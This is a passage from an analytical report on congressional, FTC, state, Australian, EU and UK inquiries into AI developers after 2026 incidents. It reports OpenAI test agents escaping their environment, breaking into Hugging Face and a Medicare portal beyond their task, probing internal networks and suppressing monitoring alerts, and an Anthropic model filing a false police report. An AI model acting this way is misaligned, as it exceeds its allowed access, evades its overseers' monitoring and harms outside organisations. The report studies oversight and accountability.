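Hawley wanted developers to be liable when their systems cause damage. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. Ohm replied that existing law offers some routes to liability, including state negligence and product liability claims, but that without a clearer statute, courts would issue confusing decisions for years. Criminal law is harder to apply because it usually requires proof that a person intended the act, and no OpenAI employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

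Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. Someone suing for negligence would have to show that OpenAI acted unreasonably, and the internal alerts and the decisions to continue would be important evidence. Under strict liability, a victim would need much less evidence of this kind, which would help people who have no access to the company's internal information. Strict liability would also give developers a reason to prevent accidents that no regulator had thought of.

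Hawley's proposal, however, would apply only when AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face attack, his main example, involved stolen data and credentials but no reported injuries, so it would probably not be covered. A broader rule could cover such an attack but might discourage disclosure, because a company that reported an incident would be admitting that it owed damages.

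#### Whether China would slow down too

Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", since the United States could fall behind if it slowed down and China did not. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, agreed that China would not pause and wanted to keep developing AI while strengthening safeguards. Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet and social media, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

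The disagreement did not follow party lines, and the two sides were partly answering different questions. Gallego's argument is plausible for agents that escape control, which would threaten the Chinese government as much as anyone else. It is less convincing as a reason to expect China to slow development of more capable models, because a government can restrict what its citizens use while building powerful systems for itself. Peters and Ernst reasonably worried about one country pausing alone, but that is hardly an argument against answering Hawley's questions, since disclosing how OpenAI classified a model would not noticeably slow American research.

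### An earlier hearing, after a company caught an attacker

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out much of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Two subcommittees of the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) held a hearing on 17 December. The committee had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Google Cloud's, Thomas Kurian, to appear. Anthropic instead sent Logan Graham, who led the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, and Google sent Royal Hansen, a vice-president responsible for security engineering.

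A specialist may be a better witness than a chief executive on how a test works. In written testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), Google described how it uses automated attacks to find weaknesses in its Gemini model and several layers of defence to protect it. Graham was well placed to explain what Claude had done for the hackers. But a chief executive can say why the company accepted a risk and make commitments that technical staff cannot.

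Anthropic also had an easier incident to explain than OpenAI did the following September. A foreign government had misused Anthropic's product, and Anthropic had detected the campaign. OpenAI's own agents carried out the later attack, and the victim noticed it before OpenAI did. This may help explain why Altman stayed away, although his reasons are not public.

Companies also attended a House cybersecurity subcommittee hearing on AI security in general, held on 4 June 2026, before the attack. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Sandra Joyce of Google and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, among the witnesses. Three hearings are too few to establish a rule, but developers seem more willing to discuss threats from other people than their own failures.

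### The letter to the administration

In their letter of 3 August, Warner and four other Senate Democrats questioned the government about its own use of safety findings. According to the text published by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

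The department restored access to Mythos 5 for some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after private negotiations. Most users had lost access to a leading model for 18 days because of a single finding. The finding may have justified the restrictions, but the public could not judge whether it did. Most findings about a model's safeguards reach legislators because a company has published them, but in this case the company had received an order and the government held the explanation for it.

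The senators made nine requests and asked for a reply within 30 days. Among other things, they wanted to know:

- how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an ability that makes a model too dangerous to release
- whether a company can see the evidence against its model and appeal
- how agencies keep a record of changes they ask a developer to make informally.

They invited the administration to put sensitive answers in a classified annex, so secrecy alone would not be a good reason to refuse.

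The senators also had a stronger basis for their questions than Casar had with OpenAI. The Commerce Department was using export control powers that Congress had delegated to it, and the senators argued that it should keep Congress fully informed of how it used them. But the senators belonged to the minority, and a letter to a cabinet secretary carries no more legal force than one to a company. No reply appears to be public. Van Hollen's September proposal to give federal agencies more information about OpenAI's models would likewise help Congress only if the agencies passed that information on.

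### The usual replies, and a case with a subpoena behind it

The requests of 2025 and 2026 took a small number of forms, and the replies to them were fairly predictable.

| Form of request | Example | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Private meeting or briefing | Warner; Ogles and Ramirez | No published account |
| Oversight letter | Casar to OpenAI and Anthropic | A reply, in OpenAI's case mostly references to published material |
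| Subcommittee investigation without a subpoena | Hawley to OpenAI | A statement to the press; no reply on the public record |
| Invitation to a chief executive | Amodei in 2025, Altman in 2026 | A specialist from Anthropic; a refusal from Altman |
| Request for an interview, with a threatened subpoena | Jensen Huang of Nvidia | He came, and answered questions for hours |

Letters were most productive when the company had already decided to publish something. Companies' replies also gave members a dated record to compare later with employees' accounts and outside research. But a legislator who receives only a list of links has no way to insist on a figure missing from the reply.

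The last row comes from an inquiry unrelated to safety evaluations, in which House committee chairs were looking into how Nvidia's most advanced AI chips had reached China. They first asked Huang for a briefing on 4 November 2026. On 12 November they gave him until the following evening to agree to an interview, "or a subpoena will be issued", according to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026). He appeared on 1 December, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, appeared the next day.

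Huang attended, but one of the chairs complained that his most frequent replies were "I do not recall" and "I don't know", as KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reported. Lawmakers also told reporters that Teter had contradicted him. By questioning the two separately about the same events, the committees still found a discrepancy that a letter drafted by the company's lawyers would probably have hidden. A committee could also separately question the OpenAI staff who advised against stopping the June test and the executives they reported to.

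When Huang testified in the Senate on 3 December, the Banking Committee voted to approve a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he missed a hearing on 17 December. Daily Sabah's *Remarkable grilling* reports that nobody audibly dissented. Republicans led all of these committees, so a Republican Congress was able to threaten a technology company and a member of its own president's cabinet. It did not threaten OpenAI, probably in part because members of both parties saw the Nvidia case as a matter of Chinese espionage but disagreed about whether restraining AI developers would help China.

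### What changes in January 2027

The Democratic senators and representatives who wrote these letters will be in the majority from 3 January, but most will not gain the power to issue subpoenas themselves. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which has no investigative powers. To compel an answer to his August questions, he will still have to persuade a committee chair, who will now be a Democrat, to ask them. Hendrix and Jackson note that Ramirez, who signed both the request for a briefing and the August letter, hopes to chair the Homeland Security Committee's oversight subcommittee. Hawley will no longer chair his subcommittee.

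Maggie Hassan gains the most, because as chair of the Senate's homeland security committee she will be able to sign a subpoena without Republican consent. She plans early hearings with experts on the weaknesses of AI systems, and described her committee's resources as "investigation and legislation" in NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026). Her starting point is the GAO's finding that chatbots could help plan an attack. She also wants to investigate recent outages at technology companies and in government systems.

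If she invites only outside experts, her first hearing could resemble September's, with informed witnesses but nobody who made the decisions. She may have good reasons to start with them, since they can tell her staff which records to request. Her chosen subject, people misusing AI, would not lead the committee directly to OpenAI's alerts or the classification of its prototype.

The committees will also have companies other than OpenAI to consider. Most of the plans that Hendrix and Jackson collected from the last week of November concern Nvidia. Lawmakers have not decided whether to create a new Senate committee to consolidate work on AI regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Until they decide, several committees may each have a claim to the subject, and a company could receive overlapping requests from some of them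 while none pursues the full record.

A company could still refuse to comply with a subpoena, and the Justice Department, under a president who opposes most restrictions on AI, might not prosecute it. But companies may prefer to avoid a dispute. Huang agreed to be interviewed before anyone subpoenaed him, and OpenAI may answer a letter from Hassan more fully than it answered Casar's.

A committee could subpoena the agents' instructions, the employees' emails to executives and any record of how OpenAI classified the models. It could also question staff under oath about earlier escapes if OpenAI never compiled a count. But the agents' earliest messages no longer exist, because OpenAI erased them when it replaced the server, a month before Casar asked for the logs.

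## Demands from US regulators and state attorneys general

While members of Congress relied on letters, two law enforcement agencies sent OpenAI compulsory demands. The FTC, which has no AI safety statute to enforce, sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI and then sued it under general business and nuisance law.

### How consumer law covers safety tests

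Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC can ask about a safety evaluation if it has reason to think that a company may have misled or harmed consumers, even without specific authority over AI models. Test results can be evidence of either deception or harm.

A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or how they use a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A practice can be unfair even if the company never made a false claim.

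The FTC had asked AI companies about their testing before. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they measure, test and monitor chatbots' effects on children and teenagers, according to CoinGeek's *US FTC launches inquiry into AI chatbots acting as ‘companion’*. Those orders were for a general study, which the FTC can conduct without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, whereas it uses a civil investigative demand to seek evidence of a possible violation.

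### A safeguard that keeps failing

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that manages customers' files and email, and advertises "strong safeguards that keep the agent within the limits you set". In the months before release, the agent exceeded its limits in 30 of 200 test runs, sometimes by deleting files. After engineers made changes, the agent still exceeded its limits in 6 of the last 50 runs, or 12%.

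The advertisement is probably deceptive. A reasonable customer would take it to mean that the agent rarely exceeds its limits, which would matter to anyone about to give it access to their email. The FTC also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it, and the last 50 runs suggest that this company had none. The company would have a better defence if it had promised only "strong safeguards", which it could call ordinary sales talk, or if the failures came from a version with the safeguards switched off, since developers often test models that way to measure their abilities.

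Now suppose the company made no advertising claims about safeguards, and customers lost files. The FTC can count small losses to many people as substantial injury. If the company alone knew the failure rate, customers could not easily have avoided the losses. The company could argue that the agent saves people a great deal of time and that tighter limits would make it useless. That argument would be much weaker if an engineer had proposed a cheap fix and a manager had rejected it to meet the launch date.

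| What the FTC would need to settle | Documents that would help | What might clear the company |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the claim matched the test results | Dated test reports, drafts of the advertisement | Tests of a different version, or a fix before release |
| Whether the claim was likely to affect customers' choices | Market research, sales scripts | Research showing that buyers did not care about it |
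| Whether customers suffered substantial injury | Complaints, incident logs | Few losses, all easily reversed |
| Whether they could have avoided it | Warnings, default settings | A clear option to approve each deletion |
| Whether benefits outweighed the injury | Cost estimates for better safeguards, records of the decision | Evidence that the fix would have disabled the product |

To prove deception, the FTC has to compare what the company's staff knew with what the company told customers, so it needs the marketing material as well as the test report.

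### When the victim is another company

The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case because the agents harmed a company that was not using the models being evaluated. The unfairness test concerns injury to consumers. The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers when a seller cheats them, but OpenAI was not selling Hugging Face anything in this evaluation. A government agency whose website the agents misuse fits the definition of a consumer even less.

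The FTC could instead point to injury to Hugging Face's users, who need not be OpenAI's customers. In 2010, the FTC won an appeals court case against Neovi, whose website let fraudsters create cheques on strangers' bank accounts. Those strangers lost money, whereas Hugging Face said the agents had accessed only five datasets belonging to customers, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The FTC can also act on likely injury, so it could argue that hundreds of agents with stolen credentials were bound to hurt somebody. It would still have to explain who was at risk and how.

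The FTC has also acted against companies that failed to take reasonable care of consumers' data, but typically those companies had exposed data that people had entrusted to them. Here that company would be Hugging Face, whose software flaws helped the agents get in.

A deception case would not require proof of injury, but it would require showing that OpenAI's claim was material, meaning likely to affect customers' decisions. OpenAI called its test environment "highly isolated" in July, weeks after agents had first escaped it. A ChatGPT subscriber may not care how OpenAI tests a prototype it never intended to sell, but a business that runs OpenAI's agents on its own network has more reason to care, especially if OpenAI relies on similar safeguards in its products.

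### What the FTC confirmed

The FTC opened its inquiry in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It sent the civil investigative demands on 14 October. Most of what the public knows about their contents comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Curi (2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The FTC confirmed more details on 26 October, according to Curi (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

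| Reported fact | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| The inquiry covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies | The FTC |
| The inquiry includes METR | A senior FTC official, to Reuters |
| The FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | An FTC spokesperson |
| Each demand is over 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies | One unnamed person |
| Outside AI organisations will receive demands later | The same person at first; Axios later attributed this to the FTC |
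| Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies must testify | An FTC spokesperson |

The spokesperson did not name the other companies, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's executives must testify. In the papers for its planned share sale, Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi wrote that the administration's focus on the company appeared to confirm this. But the FTC had demanded documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic and testimony from people at several companies, so the inquiry is weak evidence that the agency was singling out Anthropic. Anthropic also told investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and require changes to how its models are designed.

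METR is more likely to be a source of evidence than a target. It is a nonprofit, and the FTC mostly cannot sue genuine nonprofits, but the agency can demand relevant documents from anyone who has them. METR has some that the public has not seen, including its private report to OpenAI.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had already told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs from the incidents showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). He also suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test that leads to a hack, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026) reported.

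Ferguson's statement is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that the agents knew the attack was outside their task. He may have meant only that OpenAI had told them to hack something. Either way, the exact instructions matter, and the FTC can compel OpenAI to hand over their text, which Casar requested in August.

Ferguson also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which ordered AI companies in October to report incidents immediately. He may face little disagreement inside the FTC. Only he and one colleague voted when it approved a separate study of personalised pricing on 28 October, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*. Companies in that study had 45 days to respond. If OpenAI and Anthropic also had 45 days, their answers were due around 28 November, though the FTC often negotiates extensions. As of 4 November,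 the FTC had announced no action against either company and had given no date for the testimony.

### Could the FTC make executives testify before Congress?

The FTC can require people to testify under oath to its own staff, normally in private, but it cannot compel them to testify before Congress. CBS News reported that the agency could compel OpenAI and Anthropic to do so, probably because CBS misread the Axios story it was relaying, which mentioned testimony but not Congress.

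A congressional committee chair could still request OpenAI's records from the FTC instead of issuing a subpoena to the company. The FTC must keep confidential the records it compels companies to produce, and journalists cannot get them through a freedom of information request. But the FTC Act does not let the agency cite that confidentiality to refuse a congressional committee. The agency must notify the company when a committee asks for records marked confidential. The FTC might resist a request while its investigation is open.

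### California's investigation and lawsuit

In September, California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said that month that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers must prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks during testing as well as after release. The subpoena covered cybersecurity incidents beyond Hugging Face.

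On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI and the nonprofit foundation that oversees it. The state's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other people's systems without authorisation.

The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which California law defines as something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state believes the potential harm of unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value. The victims of a nuisance don't have to be customers, so this theory fits the Hugging Face attack better than the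 FTC's unfairness test does. But it is less predictable, since California courts accepted a nuisance claim over lead paint while Oklahoma's highest court rejected one over opioids.

California's investigation produced a count of incidents, which Casar had requested by letter but not received. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents by then, according to IBTimes UK, which cited the complaint.

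OpenAI supplied the figure of 80 incidents, which does not mean 80 attacks, since some may have been trivial. It may also have used a stricter definition when deciding what to publish. Even so, it published only 27, and the gap of more than 50 gives a legislator good reason to ask how OpenAI chose them.

The rest of OpenAI's response did not satisfy the state. According to the complaint, the company gave the state public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI said it had engaged constructively. The public cannot judge whether the redactions were excessive without seeing the subpoena and OpenAI's answers. The lawsuit gives California another way to obtain the records, with a judge to settle disputes over them.

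California's complaint appears to contain at least one error. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But OpenAI says its own monitoring tool alerted staff the day before the two companies connected the incidents. The alerts from June and early July, which OpenAI had not connected to a wider problem, support the state's case better.

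California also criticises OpenAI's handling of the incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. The state says OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Business Today reported that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it arrived. Both accounts could be right if the reviewer did not stop the run. In that case, OpenAI's 30-minute limit for resolving severe alerts was not yet in force, did not apply or was not met.

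The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, but a court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The injunction it seeks would probably matter most, because a judge could order changes to how the company tests its models.

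OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. This is a fair argument for rules that apply to all of them, but a weak answer to the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

Other states have also pursued OpenAI, mostly over different matters. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, leads a group of 15 states asking about the Hugging Face attack, according to Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă după scandalul AI-urilor*. Iowa was also one of the eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October. Those suits were separate but coordinated and shared large identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They mainly concern ChatGPT's effects on young users, along with dangerous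 advice to adults, and not the tests in which agents escaped, so they should not count as evidence that eight states had found fault with those tests.

### The computer access lawsuit

Before California sued, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed a complaint in San Francisco on 29 September, alleging that OpenAI broke the state's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act when its agents entered Hugging Face's systems. LASST wants a court order barring the agents from entering other organisations' computers without permission, and changes to how OpenAI develops its models, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Pusateri called the attack a serious incident but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

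The computer access law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to. OpenAI could reply that nobody at the company told the agents to attack Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes one defence but does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The internal alerts would be important evidence, since staff knew by 27 June that agents were probing the company's network. But staff could have known that agents might get out without knowing that they would enter Hugging Face.

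LASST, which does not claim to be a victim of the hack, also has to show that it has a right to sue. It is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, and says it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the attack. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he acted after Hugging Face indicated it would not, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

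A 2023 ruling supports that argument. California's Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue on a similar basis, provided that it had not spent the resources on the lawsuit itself. LASST will have to show that its educational work was a real response to the attack and not preparation for the case. The law on autonomous AI also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so LASST may need its own losses to count as harm under that law. If the case survives these objections, LASST could request some of the same internal records as California.

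### Do compulsory demands discourage candid testing?

A company that expects a regulator to read its test reports may put less in writing. An engineer might raise a concern by phone instead of in a memo, and a manager might have lawyers commission a test so that the company can try to keep the results privileged. Outside reviews are especially vulnerable because companies can stop inviting reviewers. METR had already worried that publishing its findings might discourage invitations. If the FTC demands METR's notes, developers will have another reason to hesitate before inviting outside reviewers.

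California's complaint gives this worry some support. In early October, OpenAI published its report of agents suppressing monitoring alerts, and six weeks later Bonta cited it against the company, as the Associated Press noted. A company lawyer could reasonably use this example to argue against publishing the next report.

However, companies showed no obvious retreat from disclosure in the first weeks. OpenAI published that report after the FTC had confirmed its inquiry and California had issued its subpoena. Anthropic disclosed in October that one of its models had sent a false homicide report to the Philadelphia police. But that month the Super Intelligence Force ordered companies to report incidents, which may have offset any reluctance. People outside the companies also cannot know how many memos employees decided not to write.

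Supporters of compulsion can reply that companies choose what to publish, and compelled records can show what they left out. The gap between 27 incidents and more than 80 is good evidence for this. Omissions can also come to light without compulsion. Outside researchers found the agents' posts on the German wiki, and employees revealed the ignored warnings, but neither group could have produced a company-wide count. The public learned the number because California put it in a lawsuit. If an investigation closes without a case, the records usually stay confidential, and the public may be no better informed.

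The legal theory behind these demands also affects how much they discourage testing. A company cannot safely avoid a deception case by testing less, because it needs a reasonable basis for its safety claims. It can reduce its risk by publishing its failures or making more modest claims. California's nuisance claim creates a worse incentive, because the alleged wrong is the dangerous testing itself, and every failure the company publishes is more evidence against it.

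Aviation law offers a partial model. US courts cannot admit the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident in a lawsuit for damages, but the parties can use the underlying facts. A similar rule for outside reviews of AI incidents would let METR state its judgement more freely, while regulators could still demand the logs.

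## Inquiries in Australia, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Three inquiries outside the United States started from different positions. In Australia, an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website. The European Commission had just gained the power to demand documents from developers and fine them. The United Kingdom had a respected testing institute but no law requiring developers to cooperate with it.

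### An agent in the Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, also runs a Medicare portal where researchers can look up aggregate statistics. In June 2026, as part of an internal evaluation, OpenAI gave an agent the task of researching public spending on medicines. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into the Medicare portal.

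Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) places the break-in between 4am and 5am on 19 June, Australian time. Most other accounts give 18 June, the date in the United States.

The agent saw aggregate statistics, internal file names, and parts of the server's program files and settings. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor. But the agent also created a small test file on the server, which means it could write to the machine as well as read from it.

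The delay caused more anger than the damage did. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing old agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in by Australian time (84 by the American date). OpenAI apparently took up to 54 days to discover the breach, and it then took at least another 29 to notify the agency. According to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

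That is reasonable before making a public statement, but it is a weak reason for not warning the server's owner. The agent had found a flaw that anyone else could have used, and Services Australia could not start repairing it until someone pointed it out. In July, OpenAI had reported a flaw to JFrog within about a day.

The dates also make OpenAI's reply to Congress look worse. OpenAI sent the reply at least 19 days after its security team had recorded the Medicare breach, and left unanswered Casar's question about how often internal models had exceeded their limits. The people who drafted the reply may not have known about the breach.

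### Nine days inside the government

OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. The message described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Agency staff first noticed it during a daily inbox check the next afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

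The government was therefore responsible for some of this delay, but OpenAI had easier ways to get its attention. Marles had met Altman about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is not clear whether Altman knew of the breach at the time.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September at a press conference in New York. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that he also set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. Officials had worried that OpenAI might publish first, according to almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament on 23 November at the request of Senator Fatima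 Payman.

These documents, which came from the government's files, are the best evidence in the Australian case. They show when OpenAI's email arrived and what officials did with it, but they can't show what OpenAI was doing between 12 August and 10 September, or who decided to send the news to a public inbox.

### The Sydney hearing

OpenAI apologised publicly on 29 September and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to appear before parliament's joint select committee on AI.

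"Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He told the committee that OpenAI had wanted more facts before it spoke to those affected, and had learned that it is better to warn people even when its information is incomplete. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

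That last admission matters to anyone designing an inquiry. No Australian committee could have asked about the Medicare portal in July, because nobody in Australia knew there was anything to ask about.

Kwon also gave new figures, reported in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records, going back to November 2025, for further incidents. The agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state websites. In September, ministers had named the Medicare portal and three other sites, and had described the activity on the other three as normal.

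The figure of 100 organisations is hard to compare with the 80 losses of control that California later alleged, because one incident can affect several organisations and OpenAI may have counted different things. Still, Kwon volunteered the kind of number that House Democrats had been requesting since August. He was answering a government whose website OpenAI had broken into, in a country where the company hopes to do business. Those circumstances may have influenced his decision to give the number more than any formal power did.

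Altman declined to appear. Sarah Hanson-Young, who chairs a separate Senate inquiry into the effects of AI and data centres on Australian communities, water and energy, sent written requests to Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Australian committees can order a witness to attend, but such an order is hard to enforce against somebody in California.

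Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Sydney hearing that the company had found no comparable cases involving Australian government websites. The committee may also have taken evidence in private, as Australian committees can, but the accounts in Information Age and The Straits Times cover only the public session.

### What Australia decided

The government's main inquiry was a "rapid review" by officials. Its full title, in the *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), describes it as a review of Australian government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident. It was therefore mostly about how the government should handle such events, and only indirectly about OpenAI's behaviour.

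On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. He said they included a requirement that AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. This goes further than the review, which, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), asks officials to consider reporting requirements but sets no rule or start date. The government plans to create a regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and to introduce a bill in 2027.

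Nobody has established whether the breach was a crime. In September Marles said it raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, and Albanese said the investigation would consider a referral to the police. The Australian Federal Police later told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law, but the absence of a police investigation is not evidence for that. The claim may still be right, because intent would be hard to prove.

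### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Each of its enforcement powers has its own conditions.

| Article | Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | To assess whether a provider complies |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint experts to do so | When the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
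| 93 | Request compliance measures or safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Where necessary; for safeguards against systemic risk, after an evaluation has raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When the provider intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses a request or blocks an evaluation |

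A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, whereas California can impose at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission can also reach foreign providers more easily than the committees in Sydney and London can, because a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it who can receive and answer requests.

Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a model it suspects of posing a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then begin an evaluation, even without press coverage of the risk.

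These powers only partly cover the events of the summer. They apply to providers of models on the EU market, which probably excludes the unreleased prototype, and OpenAI had deactivated it before the Commission could have asked to test it. Officials would have had clearer authority to ask about GPT-5.6 Sol or the safeguards OpenAI applies to all its testing.

### The first requests

In late August the AI Office began sending its first requests for information about developers' security practices. Providers probably had to answer them, even though they were called requests.

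Cybersecurity was a reasonable subject for the questions, up to a point. Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. That duty is mainly about protecting the model from theft. In the summer's incidents, the model itself was the threat to the outside world, which fits better under the separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Good questions would have covered both duties, since a poorly secured test environment can let an agent out as well as an intruder in.

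It is unclear which developers received the requests, and no finding or penalty based on the answers is publicly known. The Commission may have been reacting to the attack on Hugging Face, or it may simply have started using powers it had gained a few weeks earlier. It must send a provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply before imposing a fine, so a fine by December would have been surprisingly quick.

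The secrecy comes partly from the Act itself. Article 91 does not oblige the Commission to publish a request or the response, and the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. As with California's incident reports, confidentiality may make the answers franker, but the public cannot judge them.

### Britain's voluntary system

The UK's AI Security Institute had already produced some of the clearest figures on agents exceeding their limits, but it relies on developers to give it models and cannot stop a release.

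British legislators first questioned their own government. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In the letter, which the House of Commons published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what the Hugging Face incident implied for the UK's safety framework, what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. She asked for a reply by 18 September and said she would publish it, but none appears to be public.

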